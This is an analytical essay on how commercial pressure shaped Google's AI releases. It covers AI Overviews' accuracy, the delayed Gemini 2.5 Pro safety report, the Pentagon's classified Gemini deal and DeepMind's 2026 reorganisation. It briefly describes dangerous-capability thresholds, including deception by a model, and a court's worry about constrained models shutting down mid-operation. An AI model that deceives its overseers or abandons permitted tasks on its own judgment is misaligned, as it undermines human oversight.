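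Google's search revenue rose by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, and queries grew at their fastest rate in five years. Without the actual rate of query growth, these figures don't show whether an AI answer earns more than a page of links. If queries grew by more than 12%, revenue per query fell. Google cut the cost of producing each AI Overview by 90% in the 18 months to October 2024.

### Haste or tolerable error

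Google may have launched AI Overviews too early because it feared losing searches to chatbots. The overviews' errors may still be tolerable, because ordinary search results may be no better. Even a rushed product could have misled people less than the links below it.

Google had a reason to hurry, because overviews bring in more searches, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). The faults it fixed in two weeks suggest that a short delay would have helped. But Google waited almost 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. It measured its cost savings from about April 2023, so it had apparently been working with such answers for a year before the launch. If it had panicked, it would probably have put overviews into Search in 2023. The speed of the rollout looks more reckless than its date, because Google went from testing on a share of its traffic to hundreds of millions of people in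 about a week.

An early launch can't explain errors in September 2026, because Google had had 28 months to correct them. By then it was choosing how much error to accept, and on which subjects. Google can withhold overviews. Hu and colleagues found 157 that it had generated and then hidden, often with anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Overviews appeared on 7.5% of the trending queries about politics but 26.6% of those about health. They also appeared on 96.4% of the health questions Agnoli and colleagues used.

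The argument that the errors are tolerable rests mainly on Google's statement, in 2024 and again in 2026, that overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. This is less reassuring given Hu and colleagues' finding that the overview and the snippet gave opposite answers or numbers that didn't match in 20.5% of the pairs they compared. If both were answering the same question, at least one was wrong in each of those pairs, and if they are equally accurate, each was wrong in at least 10% of all pairs.

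Ordinary links would be a better baseline, but the audits compared only source quality. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews are more credible than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible than the top three links, which people are most likely to read. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages scored slightly lower than the top five results on four of six measures. Neither comparison measures how often reading the links would have left someone with a dangerous belief.

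The defence that some errors are tolerable seems good enough for questions about film stars and museums. It is much weaker for health questions, where one wrong answer can do lasting damage and the page layout discourages checking. Google has enough traffic to test the defence, but so far it has offered only a comparison with another of its own features.

### What Google would have to publish

To show that the errors are tolerable, Google could withhold overviews from a random group of searchers and have doctors and other experts grade what each group read. For each subject, it would need to publish the rate of serious errors and the number of overviews it shows. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 0.8% rate would take about 35,000 graded searches in each group, which is far more manageable for Google than for a university. Since answers change from one search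 to the next, the graders would also have to see the version that each user saw. Xu and colleagues ask only for performance targets for each category and a data feed that independent researchers can audit.

Evidence of haste would have to come from before May 2024. Google would need to publish its test results, the error rate it required for launch, any changes to that requirement, and any requests from staff for more time. If the overviews failed the original standard and managers then lowered it, the most likely reason would be fear of losing searches. If they passed a standard that Google had set well in advance, the accusation of haste would be much weaker, although the standard itself might still have been too low. The same experiment with a group that sees no overviews would also show how many searches and how much advertising revenue the overviews bring in, and so how much Google would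 have lost by testing for another month.

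## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report, 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Google published a short card 22 days after the release, and detailed results of the tests for dangerous abilities after 34 days. Critics accused Google of breaking written promises about disclosure, and some suspected that it had not finished its tests. Unlike the complaints about AI Overviews, these complaints did not concern a harmed user.

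### What Google had promised

In July 2023 Google and several other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should cover the safety tests, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies may leave out results on dangerous abilities if they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible.

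The commitment covers only models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover most large models released since, or the day of release, which would cover only models that surpass all others at that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably covered either way, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, considered it almost certainly covered.

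Google made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph I, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under paragraph VII, they agreed to tell the public how they do this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home government. Under paragraph VIII, they agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks. This paragraph has no exception, and a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

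Neither document sets a deadline, so read literally, they allowed Google to publish its report a year after the release. But a report on whether a model is fit for release is much less useful afterward, and most people would have taken the promise to mean publication at about the time of release. The White House text also includes publishing test results in a company's duty to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

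### From release to report

The dates below come from TIME; Nolan and Kahn; Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*; and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
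| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds 17 pages about its tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
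| 29 August | 157 | British lawmakers accuse Google of a breach of trust |

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the first model card, with only a brief section on safety tests. The card didn't mention outside testers, and the April update mentioned them without naming them. Google said it would publish a full safety report only "once per model family", after releasing the final version. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that specialised versions would then have no published tests of their own. A version tuned for cybersecurity, for example, can behave quite differently from the original.

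### Google's defence and the lawmakers' letter

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests on the model. She said Google uses experimental releases to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and publishes the model card with the full launch. But a few days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get the model into more hands "asap".

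Google had defended Bard's lighter review similarly in 2023, but by 2025 it was calling a model "experimental" when anyone could use it.

In August 2025, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Sixty British parliamentarians had signed it when it appeared, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories argued that once anyone on the internet can use a model, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the agencies and outside testers for each model, with the dates of their tests.

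Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.) Google told TIME that three of the other testers were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release, which Google's statement did not mention.

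The lawmakers have much the better argument about what counts as deployment, because a model available to hundreds of millions of people can do the same damage whatever Google calls it. It is less clear whether Google broke its word. PauseAI claims that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII, and the second charge is stronger. Journalists asked Google in April whether the British or American government had tested the model, and it gave no answer about the British institute until August. The answer would probably not have revealed any commercial secret.

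The lawmakers had a weaker case for early testing by a British agency, because the Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. The text also requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

### Were the tests late too?

Bankston said Google might not have finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or might have finished and decided to withhold the results until the full launch. A company can also finish its tests and be slow to write them up. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of missing tests, although without one the public has only the company's word that the tests took place. The lawmakers were right to ask for the dates of the tests, which would show whether Google finished them before the release.

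Google's safety framework suggests another explanation. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. These levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception by the model itself. Google also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below one, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level.

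Under this system, Google can release a new model before that model's own tests are done. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It may therefore have released the model based partly on tests of its predecessor. That would be consistent with its framework, but most people wouldn't call it testing a model before release.

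The assumption held this time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the longer technical report, gives the same result for versions up to June. But the model reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections.

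If Google had this result before 25 March, it withheld the result from the public for at least a month. If the result came later, Google released the model to the public without knowing that it had crossed an early-warning threshold. Neither is a catastrophe, since the threshold is well below the critical level. The second would be worse, because the jump between models might be larger next time.

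The AI Security Institute received the model for outside testing after the release, so its findings can't have influenced the decision to release it.

There are reasons to give companies a few weeks after launch to publish a safety report. A launch-day deadline gives staff a reason to rush the tests or drop more useful safety work to finish the report, and some severe risks begin before launch, when a company uses a model internally. But a company that wants a grace period can announce one in advance, and a summary of finished tests takes a few pages.

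### Why Google might not have wanted to wait

OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April, the day Google published its first card. According to Google's own card, o3 beats the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics (88.9% against 86.7%) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions (20.3% against 18.8%). Gemini is slightly ahead on graduate-level science. If Google had waited until 28 April to release the model with detailed results, it could no longer have claimed to lead by "meaningful margins". Google may not have known o3's launch date, but it could expect such a lead to be short.

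This points to competition between labs. The parent company's calendar is a less likely cause, because Google launched the model on Tuesday 25 March, eight weeks before I/O, its annual developer conference. In that year's keynote, Google (2025) said it used to save its best models for the event but was now just as likely to release one "on a Tuesday in March", because it wanted its best models in users' hands "and our products ASAP". Putting the model into Google's products was therefore one reason for the hurry, but a lab that sold only a chatbot would have had much the same reason to launch before o3.

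### Launch review and Gemini 3

Google has changed its account of who approves a model. In October 2023, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)* (2023), Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of the lab's senior leaders, recommended whether to deploy models. By May 2025, the model card described the same council as making release decisions. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while separate reviews cover the many products built on the models. Another council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, advises on the long-term risks of AGI.

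The lab had the power to approve models, at least until 2026, when Google reorganised DeepMind and transferred its responsibility team. That arrangement was closer to what DeepMind's founders wanted than the board of Google executives Hassabis described in 2021. But no outsider has a vote in any of these accounts, and a forum inside the lab can approve a model without deciding how Search will use it.

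Google has also added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to the framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

Google handled Gemini 3, released in November 2025, much better. By its own account, it published a report alongside the launch that explained how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered it safe to deploy. It gave the British institute early access and named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent evaluators. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had taken 34 days to publish the detailed results and five months to name the independent evaluators.

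The lawmakers' letter and new European rules that began to apply that August may have helped. Alphabet still owned the lab and competition was no less intense, so neither had made it impossible to publish a report on time. But one punctual report doesn't show that later ones will be on time, and Google can still decide what its voluntary reports contain.

### How other developers did

The accounts in TIME and Fortune allow a rough comparison with other launches from the same year.

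| Model | Developer | Parent company? | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | No | February | After 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Yes | March | Short card after 22 days, details after 34 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | Yes | April | Short card within days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | No | April | None planned |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | No | April | Same day |
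| Grok 4 | xAI | No | July | None by 29 August, according to TIME |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | August | Same day |

OpenAI's safety report for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, was exactly as late as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. This defence is fair if the White House commitment covers only models that lead the field when released, but poor if it covers any model beyond the frontier of July 2023. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's safety tests could not show that GPT-4.1 was below OpenAI's danger thresholds.

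Meta published its card for Llama 4 promptly, but Kahn and Nolan found it about as short and lacking in detail as Google's first one. A prompt card with little information may be no more useful than a detailed one published a month late. xAI is hard to classify because it had bought the social network X a few months before releasing Grok 4, but xAI itself was not owned by a search or cloud company.

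Two of the five launches by firms without a parent company had a detailed report on the day, compared with neither of the two by firms with a parent. This is almost no evidence that ownership matters, because two launches picked at random from these seven would both lack a prompt, detailed report 48% of the time. Journalists also tend to write about launches that go wrong, so these seven may not be typical. The two models with no report at all came from firms without a parent.

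In the week it released o3, OpenAI said that under its safety policy it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. Bankston and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the industry's race to be first. That explanation fits the reporting delays of 2025 better than one based on parent companies.

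### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand. They have to publish much less, mainly a summary of the training data. Under a voluntary code of practice that Google has signed and Meta has refused to sign, companies also send the AI Office a safety report on each such model around the time of its launch. If Google again published a safety report late, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, European regulators might therefore have safety information that the public lacked.

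California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a deadline, which the voluntary commitments lacked. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The maximum fine is $1m per violation. Alphabet's revenue is about that much every minute, so embarrassment is probably a larger deterrent than the fine.

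The Californian law also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but exempts access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A company could try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but it would struggle to argue that it gave hundreds of millions of free users access primarily for evaluation.

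## Google's cloud contracts with the military, 2018–2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Eight years earlier it had given up a small Pentagon contract after its staff protested, and had promised not to build AI for weapons. Bard, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of whether Google released AI too early, whereas a military contract raises the question of what the customer may do with a model and whether anyone can stop the customer. If Google gave up its limits for cloud revenue, commercial pressure can weaken safeguards even when it does not affect release dates.

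### The promises of 2014 and 2018

DeepMind's founders wanted a ban on military use from the start. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that under the 2014 sale agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That description does not make clear how long the ban was meant to last, and it is unclear whether the ban survived DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain.

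Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect and analyse objects in drone video. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019, and the data company Palantir took over the work. Estimates of the contract's value range from a few million dollars to $10m, a figure that Adevărul's *Google renunţă la o colaborare în domeniul inteligenţei artificiale cu Pentagonul* cites from press reports of the time. Google therefore gave up very little money, and the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if the stakes were high.

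Google's first AI principles, published in 2018, ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed a pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person choosing the target. The principles still allowed other military work, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9bn Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But they also gave staff a standard to hold the company to, and DeepMind employees quoted them in a 2024 letter against military contracts, TIME reported.

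On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance. A blog post that Hassabis co-wrote cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". According to the Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), his other reasons were that several advanced models were now widely available and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself.

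The availability argument has some merit, because one company's ban achieves less when an army can buy a similar model elsewhere. But by the same reasoning, a company could drop almost any safeguard as soon as a competitor did. Hassabis also said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with the post, as Turner points out.

### What the Pentagon may do with Gemini

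The Pentagon was already a large user of Gemini. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified AI platform built on Gemini. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that over 1.3 million personnel used the platform in five months. The same announcement lists eight companies that will supply AI for classified networks, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. These networks cover secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

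Google's agreement extends an existing $200m contract, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes the agreement's main limit, which says the AI is "not intended for", and the Pentagon "should not" use it for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including target selection) without "appropriate human oversight and ...". The contract doesn't define "appropriate", and the oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case supervised mass surveillance would be acceptable.

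The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). The Information first reported Google's terms. Reuters couldn't verify the report at the time, but people familiar with the contract later told the Financial Times that Google has no veto.

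Lawyers doubt that the stated limits are binding. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance and Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee. The word "lawful" also restricts less than it seems to, because legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it, which amounts to mass surveillance.

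Even a binding limit would be hard to check. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google can't see what anyone asks Gemini or what they do with the answers. Secrecy also weakens Google's fear of public embarrassment, the main reason it was careful with LaMDA. If Gemini misreads a drone image on a classified network, the public may never hear of it. In the release inequality, secrecy lowers k, the firm's share of the loss, and the rest falls on people who have never used a Google product.

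IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that there is no evidence of Google's models independently selecting targets. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposes the deal told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, and that he worried more about the precedent for later models. A more immediate danger is that people approve an AI's suggestions without checking them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that with hundreds of suggested targets and little time, proper review is "almost impossible".

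Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100m Pentagon competition to build voice control for drone swarms, despite having advanced in it. Google cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google thus seems unwilling to build a weapon's controls but willing to supply a general model that the Pentagon could adapt for similar purposes.

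### The letter and the union

On 27 April 2026, the day Google signed the agreement, employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google would otherwise neither know about harmful uses nor have "the power to stop them". The Irish Times reported more than 560 signatories and Bloomberg more than 580. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), which relied on a statement about the letter, reported more than 600. All three figures date from the same day, so people were probably still signing. A week later, one researcher put the total at around 1,000, a quarter of the number who signed the Maven petition.

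Google didn't back down this time. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees once used to organise.

Turner had written 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. They never replied, and Turner left in June. He argues that Hassabis's influence inside Google can't be worth much if it didn't produce a single binding clause. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, as Turner concedes, but this was the kind of decision where his influence was supposed to make up for DeepMind's failure to win independence.

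In May, DeepMind staff in London began a union campaign. In a vote open only to Communication Workers Union members there, 98% backed it (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Union recognition would cover about 1,000 staff. The campaigners want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

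DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks at Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, which could lead to a ballot of all eligible staff (tportal). DeepMind described the unions' request as one for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so even a successful ballot might give staff no say over military contracts.

### Two resignations and a lifetime ban on criticism

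Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026. Liguori objected to helping armies at all, and wrote that Google's technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She also cited Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2bn cloud contract with Israel. Kirsch's objection was closer to a standard safety concern, that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google could barely monitor what became of them, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

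Google's AI principles no longer exclude weapons. According to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and these principles, and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and said it made no exception for whistleblowing. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It also reports that Google said on 3 November it had removed the post-employment restriction from contracts for new hires. Google has not amended existing contracts,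 so current staff have to rely on the executive's assurance.

British law already overrides part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it prevents a "protected disclosure". A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An engineer who revealed that Google had supplied a model it knew to be dangerous would have a good claim to protection, but one who said only that Google shouldn't work with armies probably wouldn't, because that is an opinion about a lawful contract.

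The clause matters beyond military work because much of what outsiders know about Google's safety reviews, including the dispute over Bard, came from its employees. One worker quoted by NDTV said employees speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms. Even an unenforceable clause can deter employees who can't afford to challenge it in court.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its own $200m Pentagon contract from July 2025. That September the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

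In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for foreign adversaries. The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is suing over its losses, so it has reason to estimate them high, but even $1bn would be five times the value of the contract.

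Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would grant the request.

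### The case for military use

The Pentagon argues that an army can't depend on a tool whose supplier decides what it will do. The court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the risk depended on what the company did, whatever its motives (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can't remove Google's management the way they can remove a government.

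Those are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons to blacklist a company that had stated its two exceptions in advance and, according to Amodei, didn't want a say in individual operations.

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended Google's deal in a memo to staff. He wrote that working with governments helps democracies benefit from responsible technology, and that Google's earlier classified work included cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. Much of this work is useful and harms nobody. He also correctly noted that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems, but the Pentagon probably would not have pressed so hard for Gemini if those models met its needs.

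### Revenue, pressure or belief

The money from the contract itself was trivial for Google Cloud, which now takes in $200m about every 14 hours. An equal quarter share of the $9bn cloud contract would be worth $2.25bn, less than a week's revenue. Future work could be worth much more, because the Pentagon has requested $54.6bn for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 fiscal year alone.

Google dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so government pressure can't easily explain the decision. Google may have wanted to please a new administration, but it had been seeking military cloud work since at least 2022. Its conduct in this period is consistent with both commercial interest and a sincere belief in national defence, and its public statements aren't enough to tell the two apart.

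A belief in supplying the military is a poor explanation for the terms Google accepted in 2026, because Anthropic also wanted to supply the military and still insisted on two limits. Walker's memo said that AI was "not appropriate" for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Google still signed a contract without a veto, so it probably gave in to pressure, and the Pentagon had just shown that firms that refused would face consequences.

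That threat is more effective against a company with a cloud business. If Hegseth had given Google the same label, contractors would have had to stop using its products for Pentagon work, which would have put revenue unrelated to Gemini at risk. Google had some bargaining power too, since the Pentagon's AI platform ran on Google's models. OpenAI, under similar pressure, says it kept control of its safety settings, so Google could perhaps have insisted on better terms.

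OpenAI also accepted "all lawful" use, although it has no parent company and no large cloud business to protect, so a lab could give in to Pentagon pressure without being owned by a cloud company. Most likely, cloud revenue drew Google back into military work and made refusing more expensive, while the Pentagon's pressure determined most of the terms. There is no sign that the agreement made Google release any version of Gemini earlier than it otherwise would have.

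## Google's reorganisation of DeepMind in 2026

In August 2026 Google replaced the head of DeepMind, and in early September it moved the lab's responsibility team into the department that does Google's lobbying. Both changes reduced the independence DeepMind had kept after its failed attempt to break away. Google was trailing Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, so the episode shows how a parent company uses its control of a lab that is behind.

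The table separates what Google has announced or confirmed from what rests on other people's accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Sergey Brin urges DeepMind staff to move faster | One unnamed source |
| May | Google previews Gemini 3.5 Pro and promises it for June | Google's announcement |
| Mid-July | Gemini 3.5 Pro slips again because of weak coding | Unnamed sources; Google said only that it was testing the model |
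| 5 August | Demis Hassabis becomes chair, Koray Kavukcuoglu takes over the lab and Jeff Dean leaves | Google's announcement |
| 6 August | Executives tell staff that several teams will move from DeepMind to corporate Google | Two unnamed sources |
| August | Google may have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro | Report by the analysts SemiAnalysis |
| Early September | The responsibility team moves to global affairs | Internal email seen by the Wall Street Journal |
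| September | A Gemini model is known to have entered three companies' systems in May | Google's confirmation |
| 30 September | Google releases Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group | Google's announcement |

### Brin's call for speed and the missing model

Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall in April, as Anthropic was previewing its Claude Mythos model. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, he has no executive title but has used his standing as co-founder to direct resources. He favoured recursive self-improvement, among other areas, which is the point at which AI can improve itself without human help. Google's safety framework lists automated AI research among potentially dangerous abilities, so Brin was pushing the lab towards an ability that its own testers have to watch for.

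His urgency came from wanting the lab to catch up with two rivals, and had little to do with search advertising. The founder of an independent lab in third place might have given the same speech. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own when Gemini 3 overtook everyone in late 2025, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to restore Google's lead, but it missed a June release date and then another in mid-July. In late June Google added more programming examples to the training data, didn't get the improvement it hoped for, and returned to an earlier stage of training, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, relaying a Bloomberg report. When Bloomberg's story appeared, the launch was rumoured to be 48 hours away, according to the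 Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*. In August SemiAnalysis said that Google might have shelved the model, according to the news site 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Around the same time, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was still in testing. The next flagship Google announced was Gemini 4 Argon.

The delay counts against the view that Google releases whatever it has as soon as it can. Google held the model back even though Pichai had promised a date at the company's biggest event of the year and Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on 16 July, when investors learned that Google would miss the next date. But every account attributes the delay to the model's performance and none mentions a failed safety test, so the delay isn't evidence of caution either. In the release inequality, a model that is worse than its rivals at coding has a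 small v (the gain from each week of being early), so a firm that cared only about money would also have waited.

### Why Google was slow

Four of Reuters' sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than its rivals. Two said that limited computing capacity and disagreements between Gemini's many project leaders left too few resources for coding. The sources were inside or close to a struggling project and had reason to blame somebody else. Still, their explanations are consistent with one another, and Google's spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding.

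"Bureaucracy" could also include safety reviews. An engineer who needs one more approval before a launch may call it red tape whether it protects users or a vice president's authority. If Google tries to speed up releases by requiring fewer approvals, it could remove useful checks along with useless ones. None of the sources said which kind of approval had held up a release.

One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on coding and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps). If so, the parent company's business influenced what the lab built and led to a later release, whereas an earlier one would be expected from the usual argument about search revenue. This is a single anonymous account given after the fact, but it suggests that critics who look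 only at release dates may miss the parent's main influence.

Google can also survive falling behind for a while. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud business and the apps. This is a good argument that having a rich parent company reduces the pressure to release. But the people building Gemini don't seem to have felt much benefit. The same engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race", and said that people were burning out. Exhausted people make mistakes, including in safety work, though nobody has linked a particular fault in Gemini to overwork.

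### The change at the top

In messages to staff on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to run Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over the lab as senior vice president and reports to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

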